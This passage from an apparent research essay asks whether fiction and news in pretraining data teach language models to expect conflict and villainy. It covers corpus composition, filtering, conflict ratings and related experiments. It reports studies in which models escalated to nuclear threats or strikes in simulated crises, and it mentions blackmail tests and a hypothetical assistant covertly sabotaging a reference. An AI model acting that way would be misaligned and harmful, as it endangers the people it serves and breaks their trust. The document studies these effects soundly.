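Protagonists cooperate, antagonists try to dominate, and readers dislike the antagonists for it. Many antagonists are snobs rather than criminals. Austen's include Mr Collins, a clergyman whose main fault is pomposity.

The contrast is probably slightly less sharp than the table suggests, because the same person chose the character's role and rated the character's traits. A reader who finds a character selfish may call that character an antagonist for that reason. This hardly matters for Elizabeth Bennet, whom 80 of 81 readers called a protagonist, but it matters more for less famous characters. Outside Austen's novels, there were fewer than three questionnaires per character on average.

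Johnson, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels*, used the same survey to argue that Victorian novelists exaggerated the importance of being agreeable, and so encouraged readers to cooperate. The claim about exaggeration has some support. The claim about cooperation is a guess, because the survey recorded readers' opinions of the characters, not their behaviour after reading.

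*Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025) used language models to rate the main characters of 2,697 folktales from 55 countries. The models answered 16 questions about each character's conduct, such as whether the character cared for others, lied or betrayed anyone. They separately judged whether the tale portrayed the character as a hero or a villain, because a tale may celebrate somebody who does harm. The portrayals leaned only modestly towards the positive, and good and bad conduct were more evenly balanced than earlier research had suggested. These judgements are difficult even for people. Five trained students who rated 50 of the tales agreed only moderately, and the models tended to identify more moral content than the students did, so the researchers had to correct for this.

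### Do villains lose?

Poetic justice means ending a story so that good characters prosper and bad ones suffer. The Victorian survey asked whether each character had achieved their goals, and Pacific Standard's *Victorian Novels Provide Timeless Psychological Insights* reports that the good-hearted often get rewarded. "Often" is imprecise, though, and the share of villains who fail would be a more useful figure for language models.

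Researchers could probably estimate that share. *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs* describes how to use language models to extract life lessons from more than 9,000 plot summaries, and a similar program could record what happens to each villain. Deciding what counts as losing would be the hard part. In "The Swan-Geese", the witch Baba Yaga loses the boy, but nobody punishes her. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Wickham runs off with a fifteen-year-old girl, and Darcy pays his debts and buys him an army commission so that he will marry her. In *Othello*, Iago is caught only after Othello has killed Desdemona, so a reader could reasonably conclude that lying is wicked and also that it works.

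Crime reports usually condemn the crime without using condemning words. When a reporter writes that police have charged a man with murder, readers know from the word "charged" that the law forbids what he is supposed to have done. But a careful reporter will not call him a murderer before a court convicts him, so reports of a killing may blame nobody in particular until there is a verdict. If Shoemaker is right that resolutions make news less often than problems do, many crimes will appear in a corpus without their verdicts. Researchers could check this by sampling reported killings and looking for later reports of a conviction.

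### Ruthless heroes and interesting villains

Even stories with a clear moral don't always have a gentle one. Revenge stories, heist films and many spy novels reward a hero for deceiving or killing people. In Patricia Highsmith's *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, the main character murders a friend, forges his will and gets away with the money.

*Buffy versus Bella* (2026) draws on ratings of 2,000 characters from television, film and literature. It describes characters on two separate dimensions, one from fool to hero and one from angel to demon. A character can therefore be very heroic without being at all angelic. Averages for Victorian protagonists would tend to hide this combination.

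Villains can also be attractive. In the Victorian survey, antagonists of both sexes interested readers more than male protagonists did. Carroll and colleagues had not expected male protagonists to score so low, and suggest that mild, well-behaved heroes lack power and therefore charisma. Readers found a few characters hard to classify, such as Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights* and Becky Sharp in *Vanity Fair*, and responded to them with a mixture of dislike and pity or grudging admiration. Readers can be interested in such characters without approving of them, and that interest may be why novelists give them so many pages.

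A story has to show a crime to condemn it. Iago has the longest part in *Othello*, and most of the other characters learn what he has done only in the last scene. Before that, the play shows how he drops a hint, pretends to be reluctant to explain it, and plants a handkerchief as evidence. In pretraining, a model therefore gets far more practice predicting the scheme than predicting its condemnation. The condemnation may still affect how the model represents everything before it, especially if the corpus also contains many essays that call Iago a villain.

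### What a reader could learn

A language model can identify the moral of a text. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked students and OpenAI's GPT-4 for the morals of 144 short texts, including folktales, summaries of books and films, personal stories from the web forum Reddit, and political news. For each text, three other people compared GPT-4's moral with two of the students'. A majority chose GPT-4's as the most applicable for 68% of the texts and as the least applicable for 11%. GPT-4 was a finished assistant, not a base model, and it was given novels only as summaries, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from whole novels in pretraining.

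The students' answers also show that students can draw different lessons from the same text. One student drew the moral "Your own team can turn against you" from a news article about a budget dispute in the American Congress, while another concluded from it that compromises are important for resolving conflict. The first is an expectation about how other people behave, and the second is advice on how to behave.

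Stories about villains can teach both that villains are common, at least in stories, and that villainy is wrong. Experiments are needed to show whether a model adopts either lesson, but learning the second would not cancel the first. A person who had learned both might be perfectly honest and trust nobody. If a user asked an assistant with that character to polish a reference for a friend, it would never secretly weaken the reference, but it might suspect the user of having made up the friend.

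## How much fiction and news do language models read?

Early training corpora are easier to describe than recent ones because researchers assembled them from a few named sources. Recent corpora consist mostly of web pages, and researchers have to classify billions of them to find out how many are stories or news reports.

### Romance novels, Reddit links and pirated books

An early source was BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels that Google used to train BERT. Researchers usually gave its size as 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found only 7,185 unique ones. They also found that romance was overrepresented, probably because explicit romance sells well among self-published e-books. Models trained on BookCorpus therefore saw a lot of fiction, but the homicide rates that Morin and colleagues calculated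 may not apply to it, because their sample was full of thrillers and war novels.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The original isn't available, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) analysed a public imitation, OpenWebText. Nearly all of the ten most common sites in OpenWebText were news outlets, led by the BBC and the Guardian.

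Gururangan and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the collection. The ten sites together supply only about 10.6% of the documents, and the other common sites include sports and technology news sites and blogging platforms such as Tumblr. News probably makes up well over a tenth of the collection, but its share could be far below an overwhelming majority.

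Readers also had an unusually direct influence on WebText, because an article entered it only if somebody shared it on Reddit and other people approved. If Reddit users favour negative articles, as the Facebook and Twitter users in Watson and colleagues' study did, the news in WebText was more negative than the newspapers it came from. Researchers could check this by comparing the articles in OpenWebText with everything the same newspapers published.

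The Pile, a public collection from 2020, combined many sources, including film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles and the contents of Books3, which apparently came from a pirated file of several hundred thousand copyrighted e-books. In a preliminary look at Books3, Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors were American and British, especially writers of romances, mysteries and children's books. The mysteries must contain many murders, and the children's books may contain some deaths too, if they resemble the animated films that Colman and colleagues studied.

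### Sorting the web

Most of the text in recent open corpora comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took 200 billion tokens of this text, with junk and duplicates removed, and labeled each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They had large language models label about a million sample pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to label the full set.

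News articles made up 9.0% of the text. Creative writing, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9%. The largest formats were personal blogs (22.9%) and product pages (11.5%).

Both categories are narrow. Editorials, long magazine articles and memoirs count as nonfiction writing, which makes up another 6.6%. Film transcripts share a category with podcasts, interviews and court hearings (2.5%), so the share of film dialogue is unknown. The topic called "Literature" (4.9%) is for literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy. A chapter about a first date belongs under "Social Life" instead, and one about a murder would presumably go under "Crime & Law".

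The figure for creative writing is also sensitive to classification errors because the category is so small. On pages where the large model had fairly high confidence in the format, the small model chose the same format 92% of the time, but only about 80% of the time in its worst category. Misclassifying one personal blog in 100 as fiction would add 0.23 percentage points to the 1.9%.

Much of the news will not be bad news. If about one in eight articles were negative, as Talaga and colleagues found for Facebook posts, negative news would be about 1.1% of the text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. News with some conflict in it would make up a larger share.

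### A complete recipe

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the sources of the 5.93 trillion tokens used for the main stage of pretraining. Web pages supplied 76.1%, academic documents 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, and most of the rest was mathematics. There was no separate collection of books or news, so nearly all the novels and newspaper articles must have come in as web pages.

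If those web pages had the same make-up as the ones Wettig and colleagues sorted, news would be about 6.8% of the corpus and creative writing about 1.4%. These are rough estimates, because the Olmo developers changed the balance of topics and favored pages they rated as high quality. They sorted pages by topic but not by format, so they didn't set a share for fiction.

Even 1.4% of this corpus is about 85 billion tokens, as much text as in more than 600,000 novels of 100,000 words each. That amount is plenty for a model to learn what happens in a thriller. The share is more relevant to what the model predicts when a passage gives no hint of its genre, because fiction is then only one possibility among blogs, manuals and everything else. A model could therefore learn a great deal about villains without coming to predict them in text about ordinary life.

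The companies behind the best-known assistants disclose much less about their training data. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) points out that OpenAI has released no specific information about the data for models newer than GPT-3.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, a federal judge wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Seven million books the length of a typical novel would contain about 15% as much text as the whole Olmo 3 corpus. A closed model could therefore have trained on far more fiction than an open one. But these figures don't show how many of the books Anthropic trained on, or how many were novels rather than textbooks.

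### Quality filters

Developers throw away most of the web pages they collect, and how they choose which to keep can change the share of fiction and news considerably. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to tell pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and WebText from a random sample of web pages. The books included novels and WebText contained a lot of journalism, so both fiction and news helped set the program's standard for good writing.

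Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and tried it on articles from American high-school newspapers, which it rated lower than professional news. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. The filter thus favoured writing about contests over writing about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The experiment doesn't show how the filter treated fiction.

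Wettig and colleagues tested two newer filters on their corpus. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that a language model would rate as educational. The DCLM project's filter favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each kind of text as a percentage of the whole. The last two rows are topics, so they overlap with the formats above them.

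| Kind of text | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Both filters reduce the share of news, but the DCLM filter nearly triples the share of creative writing, perhaps because people often ask chatbots for stories. After DCLM filtering, the corpus contains more fiction than news. The DCLM filter also slightly raises the share of text about crime and law, even though it removes more than half of the news. Text about crime evidently comes from many kinds of page besides news reports.

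Developers have used the DCLM filter at scale. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages used for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, were those that a filter of this type ranked in the top 10%. Wettig and colleagues kept about 15% of their corpus, so their percentages won't match OLMo 2's exactly, but creative writing could easily have been around 5% of OLMo 2's web text. Olmo 3's quality filter was also trained partly on chatbot conversations, so it may have raised the share of fiction in the same way.

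Choosing text to improve test scores instead reduces the share of fiction. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of web text and used the results to predict the best mixture for two standard tests, one of academic knowledge and one of everyday common sense. The predicted mixture contained 0.3% creative writing and 3.1% news. A developer who used it would remove about five sixths of the fiction, even if they had no intention of removing villains.

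### Copies, quotations and plot summaries

A developer may also train a model on some documents several times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fiction is 2% of the available text and the developer uses each story three times and everything else once. Fiction then makes up 6 parts in 104 of the training text, or nearly 6%.

Developers start by removing copies. After its first round of cleaning, the *Olmo 3* team had 38.7 billion web pages, 67% of which were exact duplicates. The team removed these, then near-duplicates, such as copies of one article with different headers and footers. Removing copies probably reduces the share of news in particular, because hundreds of sites may publish the same agency report, but a murder that every newspaper covers in its own words will still appear many times.

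After removing the copies, the team deliberately repeated some of the documents it rated highly, especially technical material. The final corpus has about three times as much code as the collection it came from, and about four and a half times as much text from mathematical web pages. Ordinary web text fell by almost half. The repeated pages may have included some stories, but nothing in the published totals suggests that the amount of fiction increased overall.

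Quotations also repeat lines from famous novels many times in the text that models learn from. Most chatbots can complete the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, which appears in many essays, reviews and lists of great openings. Removing duplicate pages doesn't remove these quotations, because the pages around them differ. The Olmo 3 team also removed repeated passages within pages, but mainly those of at least 500 bytes (about 80 words), so a quoted sentence would usually remain.

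Well-known books make up more of a corpus than a count of novels suggests, because people copy and quote them. A forgotten Victorian romance might appear once, while *Dracula* appears in full on several sites and in fragments on thousands. In Veleski's study, the classics were less positive in tone than the bestsellers of their day. If people mostly quote the classics, a model will read more of the darker books than a Victorian reader did.

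A corpus can also contain the plots of novels without the novels themselves. Morin and colleagues counted deaths in Wikipedia's plot summaries, and most corpora include Wikipedia. A summary fits all the deaths in a 300-page book into a few paragraphs and leaves out most everyday events, so it contains far more killing per word than the novel does. A developer who removed every novel from a corpus but kept Wikipedia, film reviews and fan sites would still be training a model on descriptions of many murders.

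### Rating the conflict itself

The share of news and fiction in a corpus is only an indirect guide to how much conflict it contains, because a news article may be about a flower show and a personal blog may be about a bitter divorce. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measured conflict more directly in Dolma, an older open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. The researchers divided documents into three-sentence passages and rated each passage on 11 features of storytelling, including conflict and focalization (the degree to which events are told through one character's perceptions and thoughts).

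The conflict score runs from 1 to 5 and measures how central conflict is to a passage. A passage in which two people sit across from each other at a table would score 1. One in which a couple disagree about which road to take, then barely speak for an hour, would score 3. One in which people are so absorbed in a long argument that they don't notice others staring would score 5. The opposition can also come from an institution, the weather, a faulty machine or the character's own mind, so Bridget Jones's struggle with cigarettes can score as highly as an attempted murder.

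The researchers couldn't read millions of passages, so they produced the ratings in stages:

1. One of them rated 400 passages by hand, and other people rated some of the same passages as a check.
2. Three large language models rated half of the 400. The researchers chose Google's Gemma 4, which was cheap and did almost as well on conflict as the best of the three.
3. Gemma rated 25,000 more passages.
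4. The researchers trained a much smaller model, NarraBERT, to imitate Gemma's ratings. They tested it on the other half of the 400 and then ran it on the full sample.

When people rated conflict, their agreement with each other was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma's agreement with the human ratings was 0.75, and NarraBERT's was 0.61. But NarraBERT's conflict ratings were off by 0.57 points on average, slightly less than the 0.62 points by which people differed from each other. This can happen when a model rarely gives extreme ratings, because it then makes few large mistakes but is also worse at telling a fierce argument from a mild one. The ratings are probably good enough for comparing large groups of documents, but not for picking out individual passages. Focalization was easier to rate, and NarraBERT scored 0.78 on it.

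Three sentences are also too few to reveal some kinds of conflict. David's lukewarm reference for Linda would look like ordinary office mail and probably get a low score, so this method, like counting words, tends to miss deception that sounds friendly.

### Court reports and novels

Johnson and colleagues describe their full sample as about 13 million passages, but their analysis covers about 2.9 million, from roughly 785,000 documents. To select passages that told a story, they required three quarters to pass an automatic test for narrative and left out sources such as code and scientific papers. Their results therefore can't show what percentage of Dolma contains conflict, but they allow comparisons between kinds of text.

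Text with conflict also tended to have many events and changes in a character's situation. The researchers combined these features with references to time and place into a measure they call "grounded eventfulness". Web pages about crime and law and Wikipedia articles scored highest, followed by pages about politics and history. Wikipedia probably scored high more because of its dates and places than because of fighting, so the measure is only a loose guide to conflict.

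The researchers trained a program to guess a document's type from its ratings, and conflict was among the features it relied on most. So the amount of conflict differs between types of text, though this result doesn't show which types have the most.

Focalization tended to occur with descriptions of characters' emotions and thoughts, which the researchers call "interiority". More than half of the documents from Reddit and from Project Gutenberg were in the top quarter of the sample for interiority. That quarter contained almost no pages about crime and law. Gutenberg's books were only moderately eventful, and most Reddit posts were less eventful than that.

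Two example passages from Johnson and colleagues show the difference. In a court report from Norwich, a doorman describes seeing a woman demand to know who had her handbag and then punch another woman in the face. In a story, the narrator stands frozen in a café with an empty cup, listening to a man scream and thinking that it wasn't the narrator's fault. Both passages describe someone getting hurt, but the court report gives only what a witness saw, while the story gives the thoughts of someone who may be responsible.

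To continue the café story, a model has to represent a mind that is already making excuses, whereas continuing the court report mostly requires knowing how magistrates' courts work. If conflict in a corpus does affect an assistant's character, a novel may have more influence than a crime report of the same length, even if the crime report contains more conflict. This is a guess, because Johnson and colleagues studied the text but did not train a model on it.

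It would also be hard to remove conflict by removing whole genres, because conflict ratings varied almost as much within a category as across the full sample. The average spread within a category was 0.87 times that of the full sample. The ratio was 1.00 for literature pages and 1.07 for Reddit posts, so knowing that a document came from one of these groups is little help in predicting how much conflict it contains.

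A developer who wanted a more peaceful corpus would do better to choose individual documents with low conflict scores. But conflict tends to come with events and changes in people's lives, so very little might happen in the chosen documents. An experiment would therefore have to match the two corpora for eventfulness as well as length and quality.

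## How does a genre convention become a model's expectation?

A corpus with only a little fiction in it can still teach a model what happens in thrillers. Whether this knowledge affects the model's text about ordinary life depends on when the model applies it. Someone who reads thrillers doesn't expect a murder at the dentist's, because she can see where she is. A base model has only the text so far, which may not make the genre clear.

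### Guessing the genre

Developers don't usually label passages in a corpus as fiction or news, but a model still learns to tell kinds of document apart during pretraining, because doing so improves its predictions. Suppose a passage begins a sentence with "The butler put down the tray and". In a novel the next word might be "hesitated", and in a manual for hotel staff it might be "stepped". A model that gave the same probabilities in both cases would predict worse than one that used earlier clues, such as a chapter heading or a list of safety rules.

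When a base model continues a passage, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The model converts the opening into patterns of internal activity, which reflect its wording, layout and subject.
2. From these patterns it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Tokens that usually come next in documents with similar openings get higher probabilities.
3. A sampling program picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text.
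4. The model repeats the calculation on the longer text, which now includes its own words.

A text may give only weak signs of its genre. Johnson and colleagues found that text told through one person's eyes is common in creative writing, but also in personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. "I knew something was wrong the moment I opened the door" could begin a ghost story or a hotel review, and a model can assign some probability to a continuation about a ghost and some to one about a dirty bathroom.

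### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, fiction makes up 5% of a corpus. After somebody discovers a secret, a betrayal follows 40% of the time in fiction and 2% of the time in other text.

A passage begins: "Helen found out that her business partner had a second bank account." Suppose that an opening like this is 10 times likelier in fiction than in other text. Before the model reads it, the odds of fiction against other text are 5 to 95. The opening multiplies them by 10, to 50 to 95, which is a probability of about 34%. The probability of betrayal is then an average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each kind of text is:

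0.34 × 40% + 0.66 × 2% ≈ 15%

Now suppose the passage begins with "Rain hammered the windows as Helen unfolded the second bank statement." If this sentence is 100 times more likely in fiction than in other text, the odds that the passage is fiction become 500 to 95, a probability of about 84%, and the probability of betrayal rises to about 34%. The table also shows what happens if a developer halves the share of fiction.

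| How much likelier the opening is in fiction | Betrayal if fiction is 5% of the corpus | Betrayal if fiction is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 4% | 3% |
| 10 times | 15% | 10% |
| 100 times | 34% | 29% |

Halving the amount of fiction in the corpus reduces predicted betrayals by about a third for the plain opening, but by only about a seventh for the rainy one. A few words of atmosphere can therefore affect the prediction more than the share of fiction in the corpus does.

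The 15% prediction is right for all the openings of this kind in the corpus taken together, but it would be more than seven times too high if the first sentence came from a real Helen writing to a legal helpline, since the rate in text that isn't fiction is 2%. The convention affects the model's predictions about ordinary text because the opening could come from either kind. A clear sign that Helen is real would bring the figure back down towards 2%.

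The model's own words can also determine the genre. Suppose it continues the plain opening and writes a betrayal, which had a 15% chance. Betrayal is 20 times as common after a secret in fiction as in other text, so the probability that the passage is fiction rises from about 34% to about 91%. The model will then very likely continue the passage as a thriller, so one unlikely event early on can lead to many more.

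The example assumes a base model that predicts perfectly and a corpus with only two kinds of text. An assistant differs because post-training gives it strong signs that it is in a conversation with a user, and these probably outweigh most of the signs in what the user writes. Elaborate scenarios, such as those researchers use to test assistants for blackmail, may be an exception. The calculation also covers only which events come next, not which persona the model takes on.

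### Scripts from a million news reports

Programs learned expectations of this kind from news well before today's language models. In the 1970s, researchers wrote scripts for computers by hand. The most famous was for a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, sits down, orders and eats. *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2008) describes a program that learned scripts from about a million newswire documents dated 1994 to 2004.

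The program followed each person through a report and recorded the verbs attached to that person, along with whether the person was the subject or the object. It then scored every pair of events by how much more often they shared a person than chance would predict:

score(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that arrests and convictions each make up 1% of events. By chance, one pair of events in 10,000 would be an arrest and a conviction involving the same person. If the actual rate is one in 500, the ratio is 20 and the score is about 3.

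Chambers and Jurafsky gave the program a person who pleads, admits something and is convicted. It ranked being sentenced as the most likely other event in the story, followed by being paroled, fired, indicted and fined, and then denying something. When they hid one event from each of 69 news stories, the program ranked the missing verb 1,160th on average, out of about 9,000. A version that only counted which verbs appeared in the same article ranked it 1,826th. Following a person clearly helped, but the program's predictions were still far from accurate.

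Arrests and trials produce some of the clearest scripts, but they don't dominate. *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Schemas and their Participants* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2009) used only the New York Times and tracked several participants at once. Most of its 20 highest-scoring scripts were about business, politics, crime or food. Of the six that the paper prints, one is about police searching, raiding and arresting, and another is about courts upholding or overturning laws. The other four are about making goods, trading shares, price movements, and slicing and frying vegetables.

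A high score means that a script's events go together, not that the script is common. A newspaper that covered only a few trials a year would still produce a high-scoring script for trials, because one trial is much like the next.

The crime scripts in these papers mostly describe what police and courts do to a suspect. They leave out the crime itself, presumably because crimes vary more than prosecutions do. A model trained only on these scripts would learn how an arrest leads to a charge and a plea, but very little about how people commit robberies.

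In *A Database of Narrative Schemas*, Chambers and Jurafsky (2010) added the order of events. Their program placed an arrest before a conviction 684 times and after it 22 times. It placed an arrest before an acquittal only 24 times, so a model that learned from these counts would predict that an arrested person will be found guilty. The program also placed arrests before murders 54 times and never the other way round. Chambers and Jurafsky treat this as a mistake, though they note that many murderers had been arrested before for something else. The mistake may arise partly because news reports tend to begin with the latest development.

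On average, a single script covered about a third of the events in an article. Chambers and Jurafsky expected this, because a story that followed a script completely would not be news. So even a simple program that learned from journalism learned routines that left out much of what made each story newsworthy.

The choice of newspaper probably affects what a program learns. The script for frying vegetables presumably came from recipes in the New York Times, and a newspaper without a food section wouldn't have supplied it. To test this with language models, researchers could train copies of one base model on different outlets and have them continue the same openings. Sacerdote and colleagues found major American outlets' coverage of COVID-19 unusually negative, so a copy trained on that coverage should write gloomier continuations about the virus than a copy trained on foreign coverage. That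 alone would show only that it had learned a style of reporting on the virus. If its continuations about a school concert were gloomier too, the negativity would have spread to unrelated subjects.

### Does a model keep the bad parts of a story?

Editors and readers favour bad news to some extent, and a model that has learned from their choices may make similar ones. Summarising is a good test of this, because the model has to choose what to leave out.

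Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tried this with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They gave it a story and asked for a shorter version, then repeated the request with each new version, for three rounds in total. They ran five of these chains for each test. The stories came from earlier experiments in which people had passed them on. The researchers registered their predictions in advance.

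One story was about a girl flying to Australia. It included bad events, such as sitting next to a man with a nasty cold, and good ones, such as a move to business class. ChatGPT kept a larger share of the bad details than of the good ones, by about 12 percentage points. The story also had ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. ChatGPT mostly gave these a negative meaning, as people had.

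The effect was much larger for threats than for other negative statements. In a report on a running shoe, some statements warned of injury (the strap could cause sprained ankles), some were merely negative (the fabric might smell), and others were neutral. ChatGPT kept the warnings about 52 percentage points more often than the rest. It kept the negative statements only 7 points more often than the neutral ones.

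Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training text. A language model learns from text by people who passed on threatening stories more readily than dull ones, so it can favor threats without having an evolutionary reason to attend to them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary or examine the training text. The model may also have kept the warnings because the statements were supposed to help a friend who wanted to buy the shoes. Sprained ankles are more useful to know about than a smell, so a good summary would mention them whatever the training text contained.

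Most of the changes also came in the first round, so the later rounds added little evidence, and most of the tests used only one text. If the bad events on the flight mattered more to the plot than the good ones, any competent summary would favour the bad ones.

### Newer retellings

Products that summarise real news now mostly make it calmer. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. On average, 35% of the negative articles got a more neutral summary, while 9% of the neutral articles got a more negative one. The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the angry articles and added it to only 2% of the others.

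Fear was harder to remove. The browsers reduced it in 21% of the fearful articles and added it to 12% of the rest. In Perplexity's Comet browser, the two figures were nearly equal, at 17% and 14%. The fear results fit the 2023 experiment better than the results for negativity and anger do, because that experiment's largest effect was also for threats.

Older models show a weaker pattern. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), several models summarised news interviews. Most turned neutral interviews negative about as often as they turned negative ones neutral, and each kind of change affected roughly one summary in 12.

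Longer chains can reveal a tendency too small to notice in one summary. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. At each step the model had to rephrase a text, continue it, or take inspiration from it to write a new one. To find where the texts were heading, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

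If *s* is between −1 and 1, further runs bring every text closer to a resting point of *I* / (1 − *s*). Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 is at 0.24 after 50 steps and about 0.45 after another 50, approaching the resting point of 0.5.

Rude and disrespectful language disappeared from the chains very quickly. Positivity settled at a higher level when models continued a text or took inspiration from it than when they rephrased it, so more freedom led to more cheerful text. A strong general expectation of trouble should have had the opposite effect.

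Perez and colleagues also compared two models with their base versions, which helps test whether post-training is what makes assistants polite. The base versions settled at about the same levels of rudeness and positivity. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may already have cleaned the training text. But their measures cover only tone, so a chain full of polite schemers like Iago could score very well.

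The results also depend on whom the model is writing for. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on a social media post about a new job 100 times, with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The post had five versions, each expressing a different emotion. At the end, the model rewrote the result for a human reader. The table shows how often another model still recognised the original emotion.

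| Emotion in the original post | After 100 steps between AI agents | After rewriting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger survived 100 retellings in a milder form, but then often turned into hope as soon as the reader was a person. A single request changed the anxious posts far more than the whole chain had. An experimenter who tested only one kind of request could therefore conclude that the model preserves fear or that it removes it, depending on the request. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier study of rumours for this reason, because the study's chains of models passed on messages faithfully after being told to be as accurate as possible.

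The newer results don't refute Acerbi and Stubbersfield, because their 2023 experiment counted which events survived, while most later ones rated the tone of the words. A summary can mention a murder without using outraged language. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* offers a similar explanation for its own finding that the emotions in ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable. Its raters judged each retelling as a whole, so ChatGPT may have kept the bad events and added pleasant ones that balanced them.

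Repeating the 2023 experiment with current models would take many stories in which good and bad events matter equally to the plot. It should also include base models. If a base model kept more of the bad events than the good ones and the finished assistant did not, the preference would probably come from the corpus, with post-training hiding it.

### Crises that get worse

A simulated crisis tests what a model makes happen next, rather than what it leaves out of a summary. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of one model each ran an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tried five models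 and three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated to some degree, most of them even from a peaceful start. The nations tended to build up weapons against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear ones. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes justified it as deterrence or a first strike.

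Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the other side give in. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but happened. No model ever conceded or withdrew, though the models reduced the level of violence under pressure.

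Training text is one possible cause. Historians, strategists and novelists probably write more about crises that led to war than about crises that didn't. But none of these experiments changed the training text, so they can't show that it caused the escalation. A model might also escalate because it reasons badly about the goals in its instructions, or because those goals are aggressive and it reasons well about how to achieve them. For example, Rivera and colleagues described some of their simulated nations as wanting to change the world order.

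The instructions could also signal a genre. A document that lists a nuclear attack among today's options is more likely to be a war game or a thriller than foreign ministry minutes. A model could escalate in response to such a document and remain peaceful in ordinary ones. Rivera and colleagues caution that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these signs separately. Experts in international relations wrote 76 scenarios in which a state with nuclear weapons has to decide how far to escalate. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, choosing among five options that ran from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

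Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also had the highest rate of not escalating at all (58%). No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945, so even 1.9% is high by historical standards, although the experts designed the scenarios to be difficult.

Some versions added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences made nuclear answers more common in three of the eight models. Changing the country's name had a more consistent effect, with seven of the eight models choosing nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. News coverage of North Korea's weapons is an obvious possible explanation, but Jensen and colleagues note that advising different states differently may make strategic sense.

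A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Answers should sometimes differ if a model spreads its probability over several continuations, as in the example of Helen's business partner. The researchers also shuffled the options each time, which could have changed some answers. Either way, a single run that ends in nuclear war is weak evidence about how a model usually behaves.

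Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Training text could explain the difference if Japanese authors write about nuclear weapons with Hiroshima and Nagasaki in mind. But changing the language may also affect how well a model reasons and how much of its post-training carries over. A simpler test would keep the language the same and present one crisis both as a ministry memo and as the first page of a thriller. If the models escalated only in the thriller, that would be good evidence that they were following a genre convention.

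## Does a model take on the villain's character or only learn about villains?

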